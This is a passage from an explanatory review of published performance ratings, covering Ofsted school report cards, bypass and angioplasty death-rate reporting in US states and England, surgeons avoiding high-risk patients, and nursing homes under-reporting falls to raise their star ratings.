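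The government ended overall grades for state schools in September 2024, and since November 2025 Ofsted has issued report cards instead. Inspectors separately grade areas such as teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, inclusion, and leadership on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They judge safeguarding, the protection of children from harm, only as met or not met. A school like Caversham would now get a card showing both its good teaching and its failings. Head teachers' unions opposed the new scale, arguing that more grades would mean more pressure.

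The single grade was well suited to threatening a school's reputation, and like the hospital stars, it also had direct consequences. A council-run school rated inadequate had to become an academy, a state school run by a trust instead of the council, and its head could expect to be replaced. A card with many grades is fairer and probably less frightening, but it takes parents longer to read and is harder for newspapers to put in a headline. It is hard to test whether schools will improve more or less under the new cards, because all of England switched at once.

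## Who responds to published results

Market records can test the selection pathway, because patients who use published results should move to better providers. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, looked for this movement in New York's data for 1989 to 2002. Patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter, even though the reports came out years late (the 1999 figures appeared in September 2002).

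MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reports a risk-adjusted death rate of 1.58% for the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20% for the worst tenth. If surgeons' skill caused the whole difference, one more patient would survive for every 62 who switched from the worst group to the best. Yet providers did not gain market share after good results or lose it after bad ones.

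After each report card, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in New York, compared with 5% of the rest. Jha and Epstein tried to trace the 31 who stopped. Two had died, and they obtained information on 25 others. Nine were still doing bypass surgery in other states, nine had retired, and seven had taken jobs that did not involve treating patients. Of the 18 who answered questions about their decision, ten said the report card had not influenced it.

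The surgeons who left had a median age of 61, so some would have left soon anyway, and older surgeons may also have had worse results. Publication probably hastened some departures, but a comparison of good and bad surgeons after publication can't show how many. Nine of those who left went on operating in other states, so patients there bore some of the harm that New York's patients avoided.

### Studies that found some movement

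*Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities* (Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues, 2004) compared the surgeons Medicare patients chose before and after December 1991, when New York first published death rates among surgeons' patients. The study covered 13,078 patients, who each had about 72 surgeons in their region.

They split each surgeon's death rate into the part people could have guessed from the surgeon's hospital, experience and fees, and the difference between that guess and the published rate, which was new information. The table shows how the odds of choosing a surgeon changed with each characteristic. A figure below 1 means that patients were less likely to choose a surgeon with a higher value for that characteristic.

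| Increase in | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate people could have guessed, by 1 point | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Death rate that was news, by 1 point | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Surgeon's experience, by 1 year | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Patient's share of the fee, by $100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Referring doctor's use of the surgeon's hospital, by one unit | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The second row shows the effect of the report card. A surgeon whose death rate was one percentage point higher than people would have guessed lost about 6% of patients. That is a modest loss, given that one point means an extra death in every hundred operations. Patients also seem to have relied less on experience as a sign of quality once they had a better one. The change in the effect of fees is harder to interpret because Medicare began to change how it paid surgeons in 1992.

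The news influenced choices about equally for black and white patients, but it had no detectable effect for patients from the least educated neighbourhoods. Those patients became more likely to get a surgeon with a high guessable death rate. Mukamel and colleagues suspect that better-informed patients crowded them out by filling the best surgeons' schedules. If so, switching surgeons reduces deaths by less than the switchers' own lower risk implies, at least until good surgeons can take on more work. However, the estimates for the least educated neighbourhoods are for a place more than four standard deviations below average in education, so they depend heavily on the model.

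Cutler and colleagues found a larger response at hospitals that the state had marked as significantly worse than average. These hospitals lost about five bypass patients a month in the following year, or 10% of a typical hospital's volume. Hospitals marked as unusually good gained no clear advantage. The entire decline was among patients at below-average risk, who usually have more time to choose. Later estimates were still negative but too imprecise to show whether the decline lasted.

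Pennsylvania has published bypass surgery results since 1992. *Do bad report cards have consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2011) found that poorly rated and unrated surgeons there lost patients, while highly rated surgeons gained none. People may have taken a missing rating as a bad sign.

### Why cardiologists matter

Most heart patients reach a surgeon through a cardiologist, and cardiologists seem to have changed their referrals little in response to published results. Andrew Epstein studied their referrals before and after Pennsylvania's report card of May 1998. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, he inferred each patient's referring cardiologist from records of catheterisation, a test done before heart surgery.

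Prang and colleagues describe another researcher's study, in which the share of referrals going to low-mortality surgeons did not change (standard error 0.8 percentage points) and the share going to high-mortality surgeons fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4). These results rule out a large shift of patients to low-mortality surgeons, but high-mortality surgeons could still have lost a substantial fraction of their referrals. If they began with 4% of all referrals, for example, the margin of error would allow a fall of about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of their referrals.

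In a survey cited by Mukamel and colleagues, 38% of New York cardiologists said that report cards on cardiac surgeons affected their recommendations. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports a second survey from 2011, after 20 years of publication. Almost all of the cardiologists (94%) knew about the report cards, but only 25% said they had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals. Lack of awareness therefore can't explain the limited influence. Cardiologists may distrust the figures, or may prefer surgeons they know, often at a hospital where they work themselves.

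Insurers may also respond to published results, and they can steer thousands of patients away from a surgeon by leaving the surgeon out of their network. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2002) examined the contracts of 78% of New York's managed care organisations, insurers that limit which doctors their members can use. Surgeons with worse risk-adjusted death rates were less likely to have a contract. But only 20% of these insurers had earlier told the team that the reports were a major factor in contracting. Insurers could have favoured good surgeons for other reasons, such as the surgeons' reputation among doctors, so the contracts are weak evidence that publication changed anything.

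### Reconciling the findings

These studies disagree less than they appear to. Jha and Epstein tested whether market share generally followed performance, whereas the teams led by Cutler and Wang found losses only among the worst performers. A test across all providers can miss a response confined to a few. The change in market share would also be small. Jha and Epstein's analysis included 31 hospitals, so the average hospital had about 3.2% of the market, and losing a tenth of its patients would reduce that to 2.9%. Ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide a drop of that size.

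The age of the programme may matter too. Mukamel's team studied the first release of surgeons' results, when the reports contained the most new information. By 1998, Pennsylvania's cardiologists had seen earlier report cards. If a new one mostly confirmed what they believed, they had no reason to send patients elsewhere.

Some of the apparent movement may have occurred because surgeons with poor results retired or cut back, which would reduce a hospital's operations even if no patient had read a report. Cutler and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and the departures that Jha and Epstein found make it more plausible. It would also explain why the marked hospitals lost patients while no particular group of hospitals clearly gained them.

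### Profit and pride in Pennsylvania

A surgeon who improves after a bad report might be trying to keep patients or might dislike being worse than other surgeons. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) tried to measure the two motives separately. He called the first extrinsic, because the reward is profit, and the second intrinsic.

In economic theory, surgeons who care only about profit should change their work in response to a report card only if it affects demand. A surgeon whose patients would come regardless should not react, even to a very bad result. Any reaction to results that don't affect demand must therefore have a cause other than profit.

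To measure the profit motive, Kolstad modelled how patients chose surgeons and how much more their choices depended on quality once report cards existed. This gave an estimate of how much each surgeon stood to gain from improving, which varied with the alternatives open to patients. To measure the intrinsic motive, he used what surgeons learned about their own standing. They already knew how many of their patients had died, but a fair comparison with surgeons across the state was new to them. In outline, the calculation is:

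change in a surgeon's death rate = effect of the change in profit incentive + effect of the news about relative performance + everything else.

Two hypothetical surgeons show how to separate the effect of competition from the effect of learning about one's own performance. One has no rivals nearby and learns that she is much worse than her peers, while the other has many rivals and learns nothing new. If the first improves more, profit can't be the main reason. With many surgeons who differ in how much competition they face and how much they learn, a statistical model can estimate both effects at once.

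Kolstad found that intrinsic motivation produced four times as much improvement as the profit motive.

The ratio depends on several assumptions. The model of patients' choices has to capture all the financial consequences of a bad report. If hospitals also used the figures to set pay or decide whom to keep, surgeons who improved to protect their jobs would look intrinsically motivated. Kolstad also had to infer what surgeons believed beforehand. Regression to the mean would inflate the estimated intrinsic response unless the analysis fully removed it.

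The four-to-one ratio can vary with how patients behave. Surgeons' profit motive was weak in Pennsylvania partly because patients there responded weakly to quality. If patients had switched surgeons more readily, surgeons would have had more to lose and the ratio would probably have been smaller.

The largest uncertainty for disclosure policy is what "intrinsic" includes. Pennsylvania's results were public, so a surgeon could have improved out of professional pride (the change pathway) or to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues (the reputation pathway). Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012) cites Chen and Meinecke's finding that quality in Pennsylvania improved when the report cards were public, and concludes that report cards improve quality only if the public gets them. That conclusion is too strong, given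 the large fall in deaths in Ontario under confidential reporting, but the finding is a reason not to read Kolstad's result as proof that private feedback would have worked as well.

### What surgeons say they do

Surgeons often deny that published results affect them. In *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues (2019) studied the heart surgery department of an English hospital between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed five surgeons, two other staff members, three people who managed or commissioned services, and six regulators, policymakers and leaders of the profession. They also sat in on ten of the monthly private meetings where surgeons discussed deaths and other serious cases.

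The surgeons accepted publication grudgingly. One senior surgeon said he had never visited the websites, did not look at his own figures, and would go on doing what he thought best for the patient. He said publication "has had no impact on me at all". But the department had hired its own data analyst, and senior surgeons checked the figures before managers received them. Exworthy and colleagues interpret this as a way for surgeons to keep control over the figures and their purpose. Managers could monitor surgeons more closely than before, but largely on terms the surgeons had set.

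Those arrangements suggest that the figures mattered more than the senior surgeon admitted, since a department that did not care about its published death rate would have little reason to check it so carefully. But checking the figures does not in itself improve care, and the private meetings about deaths did not depend on publication. The evidence comes from one hospital, which was among the first in England to put its results online, when surgeons could still decline to take part.

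### Counting studies of selection and improvement

The review by Prang and colleagues covers 45 studies of doctors and hospitals. Fifteen of 21 studies (71%) found a positive effect on efforts to improve quality, which is not far from the five of eight (63%) that found one on how people chose providers. The share for selection falls to five of ten if it includes two studies of whether surgeons avoided risky patients.

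The count of 15 positive studies also overstates the evidence for improvement. Three of them come from a single trial of published prescribing rates in Hubei, China. One of these three found that patients' odds of getting a combination of antibiotics fell by 13%, but that their odds of getting any antibiotic rose by 8% and of getting an injection by 25%. Another of the 15 is the study of waiting times in England, where chief executives could lose their jobs. An organisation that improves after publication may be protecting its reputation or its market share, so even a sound positive result does not show that the change pathway was responsible.

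In a randomised trial in Michigan, people encouraged to use a report on family doctors chose doctors with higher patient satisfaction, but not better clinical quality. In a Dutch trial, family doctors who received hospital report cards sent slightly more breast cancer patients to hospitals that scored well, but did not change where they sent people for cataract, hip or knee operations. Both trials suggest that readers use only the parts of a report that matter to them.

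### Nursing homes before and after the stars

American nursing homes allow a comparison because the same federal website changed its format. The quality indicators that CMS introduced in 2002 had little effect on which homes people chose. A study by Grabowski and Town, quoted by Healthcare Economist, found the indicators "generally unrelated to facility quality and consumer demand", though homes with more competitors improved more than others.

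The star ratings introduced in December 2008 had a clearer effect. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) estimated that one-star nursing homes typically lost 8% of their market share and that five-star homes gained about 6%. Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) compared homes whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for another star. They found that those with the extra star later admitted more new residents, so people were responding to the star itself.

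The star ratings probably succeeded where the earlier indicators had failed because they combined many measures into one symbol. Simplicity can't fully explain why they worked better than published death rates for heart surgeons, since a death rate is also a single number that anyone can understand. Heart patients mostly relied on cardiologists, who kept referring patients to the same surgeons, and many needed surgery urgently.

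The evidence for selection is therefore strongest in nursing homes since 2008 and in the Pakistani villages where parents could choose among several schools. In heart surgery, the evidence favours a response by surgeons and hospitals themselves, but it is unclear how much of that response depends on the results being public. The comparison of Welsh and English schools gives clearer support for the role of reputation.

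## Avoidance of high-risk patients

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon of average skill sees 95 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying from the operation, and five very sick patients, each with a 30% risk. The state's risk-adjustment model does not account for everything wrong with the very sick patients, so it estimates their risk at 15%.

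| | Operates on all 100 | Refuses the five sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths, on average | 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Expected deaths under the model | 1.9 + 0.75 = 2.65 | 1.9 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Published rate, if the state average is 3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

Refusing five patients cuts the published death rate by more than a fifth. If half of those five would die without the operation, the refusals lead to one more death on average (2.5 instead of 1.5), and none of the deaths among the refused patients will appear in any surgeon's figures.

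A perfect model would put the sick patients' risk at 30%, and the average surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths would then be 1.00 with or without them. Dranove and colleagues explain that surgeons would still have some incentive to avoid these patients, partly because they fear bad luck. Suppose a surgeon has had two deaths where the model predicts two, and then takes one more patient with a correctly estimated 30% risk. The surgeon's ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.30 if the patient dies and falls to 0.87 if the patient survives. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 1.00, but a surgeon who fears a bad rating more than they want a good one may still refuse the patient.

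The other reason to refuse high-risk patients applies to surgeons who are weak mainly in difficult cases. Suppose one does as well as anyone with ordinary patients, but 45% of the very sick ones die instead of 30%. Operating on everyone leads to 4.15 deaths where a perfect model predicts 3.4, a ratio of 1.22. Refusing the five very sick patients lowers the ratio to 1.00. Refusal helps these patients, provided that a better surgeon takes them.

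### What surgeons and cardiologists report

For *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (1999), Burack and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to all 150 heart surgeons in New York State. Of the 104 who replied, 62% had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting. High-risk bypass patients were also more likely to go without surgery than patients with a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery), whose results the state did not publish. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on someone with an aortic tear and the same operative risk.

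This comparison accounts for the risk of the operation but not the risk of going without it. An aortic tear near the heart is usually fatal within days unless a surgeon repairs it, whereas drugs or angioplasty can help many bypass candidates. Surgeons therefore had reason to accept more of the aortic patients even without report cards.

Cardiologists who perform angioplasty gave similar answers. In *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making*, Narins, Dozier and colleagues (2005) surveyed the cardiologists included in what was then New York's latest report. Of those who replied, 79% agreed that publication had influenced their decision about whether to treat individual patients "in certain instances", and 83% agreed that some patients who might benefit from angioplasty may not get it because of publication. In a later survey in New York and Massachusetts,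 described in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019), almost two-thirds admitted avoiding angioplasty at least twice because they worried about their published results.

These answers do not show how many patients went without treatment. "Certain instances" could mean once in a career, and a patient refused by one surgeon may find another. Doctors who dislike publication also have a reason to describe it as harmful, and 85% of Narins's respondents thought New York's risk adjustment did not protect doctors who took riskier cases. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In Burack's survey, 70% of surgeons reported no change in their practice, so nearly a third must have reported both no change and refusing a high-risk patient, perhaps because they did not consider one refusal a year to be a change.

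### Who received bypass surgery

Researchers have to follow everyone with a disease, including those who never had an operation, to find out whether sick patients lost access to surgery. Dranove and colleagues did this with Medicare records of elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so report cards can hardly change who arrives at hospital with one. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with trends in other states. They used the amount hospitals had spent on patients in the previous year to measure how ill they already were.

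| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

In the two states with report cards, the average bypass patient was healthier than before, although the average heart attack patient was not. The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, had no more bypasses, and their chance of having angioplasty fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Their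 readmissions for heart failure rose by about two points, compared with an average rate of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, with no significant rise in the other.

Missed procedures alone can't explain the harm. Fewer than two in every 100 sicker patients missed an angioplasty, yet two more in every 100 came back to hospital with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues point to delays, because fewer patients had tests and procedures within a day of arrival, and to other changes in practice that they could not observe. Something unrelated to report cards could also have affected care in the two states. But the increase in heart failure remained, though somewhat smaller, when the researchers compared the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

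Dranove and colleagues also argue that New York's bypass deaths fell because the patients were healthier, rather than because surgery improved. They found that report cards seemed to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point among patients who had a bypass, but deaths did not fall among all heart attack patients.

This argument is weaker than the study's evidence of avoidance. Only about 13% of heart attack patients had a bypass, so a fall of one percentage point in their death rate would lower the rate for all heart attack patients by about 0.13 points, too little for the study to detect. The death rate after bypass also fell by at least one point both among patients who had been in hospital the year before and among those who had not, which a shift from the first group to the second can't explain. Selection could explain it only if surgeons also chose healthier patients within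 each group, using information missing from the records.

A surgeon who is unsure of a patient's risk might also use race as a crude guide to it. *Racial profiling* (Werner, Asch and Polsky, 2005) found that the gap in bypass rates between white heart attack patients and black and Hispanic ones widened immediately after New York's first report card, but did not change significantly in comparison states. The gaps in angioplasty and diagnostic tests changed no more in New York than in the comparison states, which suggests that decisions about bypass surgery caused the widening, not worse access to heart care in general. The gap in bypass rates later returned to about its earlier size.

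The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supported Mukamel and colleagues' study of surgeon choice, draws a more hopeful conclusion from it, namely that report cards can help minorities reach the best surgeons. Both findings can be true because Mukamel's team studied which surgeons operated on patients, while Werner's team studied who got surgery at all.

### Studies that found little or no avoidance

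California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that Peterson and colleagues found a fall in the share of older New Yorkers having their bypass in another state, from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. This is evidence against widespread refusal of patients who were well enough to travel, since more of them should have gone elsewhere if surgeons were turning many away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass. That is consistent with Dranove's results, since the overall rate can rise while the sickest patients miss out.

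Hannan and colleagues reported in 1997 that taking high-risk patients did not worsen the risk-adjusted death rates of surgeons and hospitals in New York. Surgeons may therefore have had less to gain from refusing these patients than they believed, although the belief alone could lead them to refuse.

Shahian and colleagues studied bypass surgery in Massachusetts during 12 years of public reporting, from 2003 to 2014. The average predicted risk of the state's patients was above the national average until 2007 and about equal to it afterwards, which does not suggest avoidance. But fewer of them were emergency cases, were in shock or had previously had heart surgery, and the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

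The most convincing evidence against avoidance comes from bowel cancer surgery in England, where surgeons' death rates became public in June 2013. Vallance and colleagues (2018) followed 115,432 people diagnosed between 2011 and 2015, whether or not they had surgery. The share who had a major operation was 63.3% before publication and 64.1% after it. The predicted death rate for planned operations stayed at 2.7%, while the actual rate fell from 2.8% to 1.9%. Surgeons also did not relabel planned operations as emergencies to keep them out of the published figures. They may have had less reason than heart surgeons to refuse high-risk patients, because deaths after planned bowel surgery are rare and most patients have no other realistic hope of a cure.

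### Angioplasty after a heart attack

New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania have also published death rates after angioplasty. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare patients who had heart attacks in these states with those in seven nearby states without public reporting. In 2010, 37.7% of patients had angioplasty in the reporting states and 42.7% in the others. The gap was similar for patients with cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, a sudden failure of the heart to pump enough blood to keep the organs working (41.5% against 46.7%).

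Such gaps could reflect local habits that are older than publication. Massachusetts provides a better test, because it began publishing during the study.

| Patients who had angioplasty | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% | +0.5 |
| All heart attacks, non-reporting states | 41.8% | 45.6% | +3.8 |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% | −0.3 |
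| Shock or cardiac arrest, non-reporting states | 36.6% | 44.8% | +8.2 |

Both differences in trend were statistically significant after adjustment (P = 0.03), but they arose because use grew in the other states while hardly changing in Massachusetts. Publication may have made Massachusetts doctors too cautious to follow the trend. Alternatively, they may have had less room to increase use, at least for patients in shock or cardiac arrest, whom they already treated more often than doctors in the other states did.

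Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, studied pumps and other devices that keep blood moving in patients with shock. Doctors used them for 32.2% of matched patients in New York and Massachusetts and 36.4% in nearby states. The difference was larger for patients who had not had a heart attack. Angioplasty reports would rarely cover those patients, so something other than publication probably accounts for part of the difference.

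British results for individual cardiologists have been public since 2012. Kelham and colleagues summarise their group's study of over 120,000 angioplasty patients in London between 2005 and 2015, which found no sign of avoidance. Patients became older and more likely to be in shock, yet deaths within 30 days fell by 35% after publication. The study left out people who never had the procedure, so it could not count refusals, but widespread avoidance should have made shock rarer among those treated. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure from published results because their patients have less choice.

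### When refusal harms patients

Some patients will die with or without a procedure, so refusing it spares them a pointless operation. Others would do better with a different surgeon. In Burack's survey, refusals were more common among surgeons who did fewer than 100 operations a year or had been in practice for less than ten years. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals treated sicker heart attack patients after publication than before. Some refusals may therefore have sent difficult cases to more experienced doctors.

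Death rates among treated patients can't show whether doctors were right to refuse treatment to others. Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, found that heart attack patients who had angioplasty had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital in New York and Massachusetts than in nearby states, while those who did not have it had 30% higher odds. One would expect both differences if cardiologists stopped performing angioplasty on their sickest patients, whether or not the procedure would have saved them.

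The useful measure is deaths among everyone with the condition. Joynt and colleagues found no overall difference in mortality between reporting and non-reporting states, although Medical Xpress (2012) reports higher mortality in reporting states for the most severe type of heart attack. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive angioplasty* (2012), some of the missing procedures may have been futile or unnecessary.

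Waldo and colleagues found 21% higher odds of death in hospital across all heart attack patients in reporting states. Longer stays may explain part of this. In Singh's data, the median stay for patients with shock was 12 days in reporting states and 9 days in the others, so more deaths would have happened before discharge.

### Remedies

In 2006 New York stopped counting heart attack patients with cardiogenic shock in its published angioplasty figures. James McCabe and colleagues compared subsequent changes in New York with trends in Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and California. They used records of 45,977 such patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Pharmacy Times' *Public reporting could decrease surgeries increase mortality* reports that angioplasty became 28% more common among these patients in New York and 9% more common in the other states. Healio's *Change in public reporting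 standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that the patients' risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

These figures include patients who did not have angioplasty, so they are the best evidence that avoidance had cost lives. But the fall in deaths is too large for angioplasty alone to explain. If, before the change, about 40% of New York's patients had the procedure and 45% died, then procedures rose by roughly eight per 100 patients and deaths fell by roughly seven, relative to the other states, so nearly every extra procedure would have had to save a life.

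Relabelling may have contributed. Once shock kept a patient out of the figures, cardiologists had a reason to record it in borderline cases, which would add healthier people and lower the death rate among patients recorded as having shock. An editorial quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients* called for stringent criteria for shock. But strict criteria let officials decide afterwards that a patient's shock did not qualify, which Singh and colleagues think may be why angioplasty for shock remained less common in New York than elsewhere. The state added a second exclusion in 2010, for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, according to *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*. Exclusions also remove public scrutiny of the cases in which skill may matter most.

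Another option is to report by condition instead of by procedure. If a hospital's figure covers everyone who arrives with a heart attack, the hospital cannot exclude a patient by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues examined California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness, and found no robust evidence that surgery had shifted to healthier patients. This is weak support for reporting by condition, because the two states' reports relied on routine discharge records and the researchers doubted that anyone had paid the reports much attention. Reporting by condition also works better for emergencies than for chronic heart disease, where it is less clear which patients to count and when to start counting them.

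Publishing results by team reduces the effect of each death on the published mortality rate. One extra death raises the rate of a surgeon with 100 patients by 1 percentage point, but that of a hospital with 500 patients by 0.2 points. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, an American professional body, gives its star ratings to hospital programmes rather than individual surgeons, according to Leivaditis and colleagues.

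The support for team reporting is mostly opinion. In *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, 89% of trainees favoured publishing hospitals' death rates and 23% favoured publishing individual surgeons' rates, but only 44 people replied. Surgeons also have an obvious interest in being less exposed. Even under team reporting, a hospital worried about its own rating can press surgeons to refuse risky cases.

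The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality* suggests that sending results only to the doctors assessed might encourage them to improve without giving them a reason to avoid high-risk patients. However, this approach would lose any improvement that comes from doctors' concern for their public reputation.

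## Nursing home ratings and self-reported data

A nursing home can improve its published figures by not reporting a resident's fall, without having to turn anyone away. Staff assess each resident on arrival, every 90 days and on departure, and send the results to a federal database called the Minimum Data Set. CMS calculates many of its quality measures from these assessments, so homes supply much of the evidence for their own ratings. They have a reason to make this evidence look good, since one-star homes lose residents and five-star homes gain them.

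### How the stars add up

A nursing home's overall rating starts from its inspection rating. The home gains one star for excellent staffing and another for excellent quality measures, and loses one for each of these areas rated at one star. Until July 2022, a staffing rating of four or five stars earned the extra star, but CMS now requires five. This table shows how the earlier rule applied to a hypothetical home with three inspection stars.

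| What the home reports | Inspection | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average staffing and results | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| More nursing hours | 3 | 4 (+1) | 3 | 4 |
| More nursing hours, fewer falls and pressure ulcers | 3 | 4 (+1) | 5 (+1) | 5 |
| Very poor staffing and results | 3 | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 1 |

The inspection result is the same in all four rows. In the system's early years, homes reported their own staffing figures as well as the assessments, so a home with average inspections could get the top rating through the data it reported.

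Nursing home ratings rose quickly between 2009 and 2013. According to Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system*, the share of homes with five stars for quality measures rose from 11% to 33%. The share with five stars overall rose from 11% to 25%, and the share with one star overall fell from 22% to 10%. Better care or better paperwork could explain these changes.

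### Separating inflation from improvement in California

In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal tried to tell the two apart using data from 2009 to 2013 on more than 1,200 homes in California, which also collects homes' financial accounts and residents' complaints. NIHCM, a health care foundation that supported the research, describes the method.

The researchers first calculated the average daily profit per resident at each star level to show how much a home could earn from a higher rating. Homes with more to gain were more likely to raise their overall rating through self-reported figures. This suggests that some homes inflated their figures, but homes with more to gain also have more reason to improve their care.

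If care had improved, inspectors should have noticed some of the improvement, but self-reported scores had little correlation with inspection results in the same year or the next. Inspections are an imperfect measure of care, partly because they also cover things like kitchens and administration. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* adds that, according to some critics, homes can predict the visits well enough to fix problems before inspectors arrive.

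Complaint numbers were similar among homes with the same inspection rating but quite different among homes with the same overall rating. The stars that homes gained through self-reporting were therefore a poor indicator of residents' satisfaction. However, complaints and inspection ratings agree partly because faults that inspectors confirm after a complaint count towards the inspection rating.

To estimate how many homes inflated their ratings, Han and colleagues used a group of homes with no sign of inflation to model the highest rating a home with given characteristics could plausibly reach. They then flagged other homes whose actual rating was higher. NIHCM gives the result as at least 6% of homes, and Brookings as between 6% and 12%. A range is more believable than a single figure because the estimate depends on which homes the researchers trust and how high they set the maximum. Even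 12% may be too low, because a home could inflate its figures without exceeding its maximum. If the trusted homes also under-reported, the modeled maximums would be too high, and some inflated ratings would fall below them.

### Checking reports against hospital bills

A more direct method is to compare nursing home records with hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall, the hospital bills Medicare for treatment, and the nursing home has to record the fall in a discharge assessment. Researchers can link the two records and count the falls that homes didn't report. *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) found that homes had reported only 57.5% of falls that caused major injuries. A similar study in 2022 found that homes had reported 55% of serious pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or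 sitting too long in one position. Other researchers have found unreported infections.

Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, extended the method to 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017. They counted only residents who returned to the same home after their hospital stay, so that staff were likely to know what had happened. Homes reported 60.0% of 98,669 major falls among long-stay residents and 67.7% of 39,894 severe pressure ulcers. The averages conceal a wide spread:

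| Homes by share of major falls reported | Under 50% | 50–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 3,928 | 4,927 | 3,813 |
| Average share reported | 33.0% | 68.4% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Published rate of falls with major injury | 2.63% | 3.51% | 3.71% |
| Average stars for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Average stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

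The homes in the first and last columns sent residents to hospital after falls at almost the same rate, but the published rate was 29% lower in the homes that reported least. Those homes also had slightly better quality ratings and slightly worse inspection results.

About 70% of homes reported fewer than 80% of their major falls, a far larger share than Han and colleagues flagged. The two findings are compatible because falls are only one of 15 measures in the quality rating, so leaving out a few falls will rarely gain a home a whole star.

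Much of the under-reporting may not be deliberate. A manager set on hiding bad results would presumably hide both falls and ulcers, yet states whose homes were better at reporting falls tended to be worse at reporting ulcers. Sanghavi and Chen base their explanation on the finding that homes more accurately reported whichever problem their residents had more often. Serious falls were more common among White residents and severe ulcers among Black residents, and American nursing homes are largely segregated by race.

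### The inspector general's check on falls

The inspector general of the US health department repeated the exercise for July 2022 to June 2023. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put a Medicare patient in hospital. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) reports that 1,911 residents died during the resulting hospital stay.

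For-profit homes left out 45% of falls, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%. The rate varied much more between states, from 21% in South Dakota to 61% in California and 64% in Washington, DC. Local training or inspection practice may matter more than ownership.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0–2%) had failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, while those with the highest (5% or more) had failed to report about a third. HHS OIG concludes that low published rates probably reflect missing reports rather than few falls. The pattern arises partly because every omission, deliberate or not, lowers a home's published rate and raises the share omitted. It therefore can't show that homes with low rates were cheating, but it makes a low rate a poor reason to choose a home. One five-star home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls and had a published rate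 of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

The overall stars were not much affected. Five-star homes omitted 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%.

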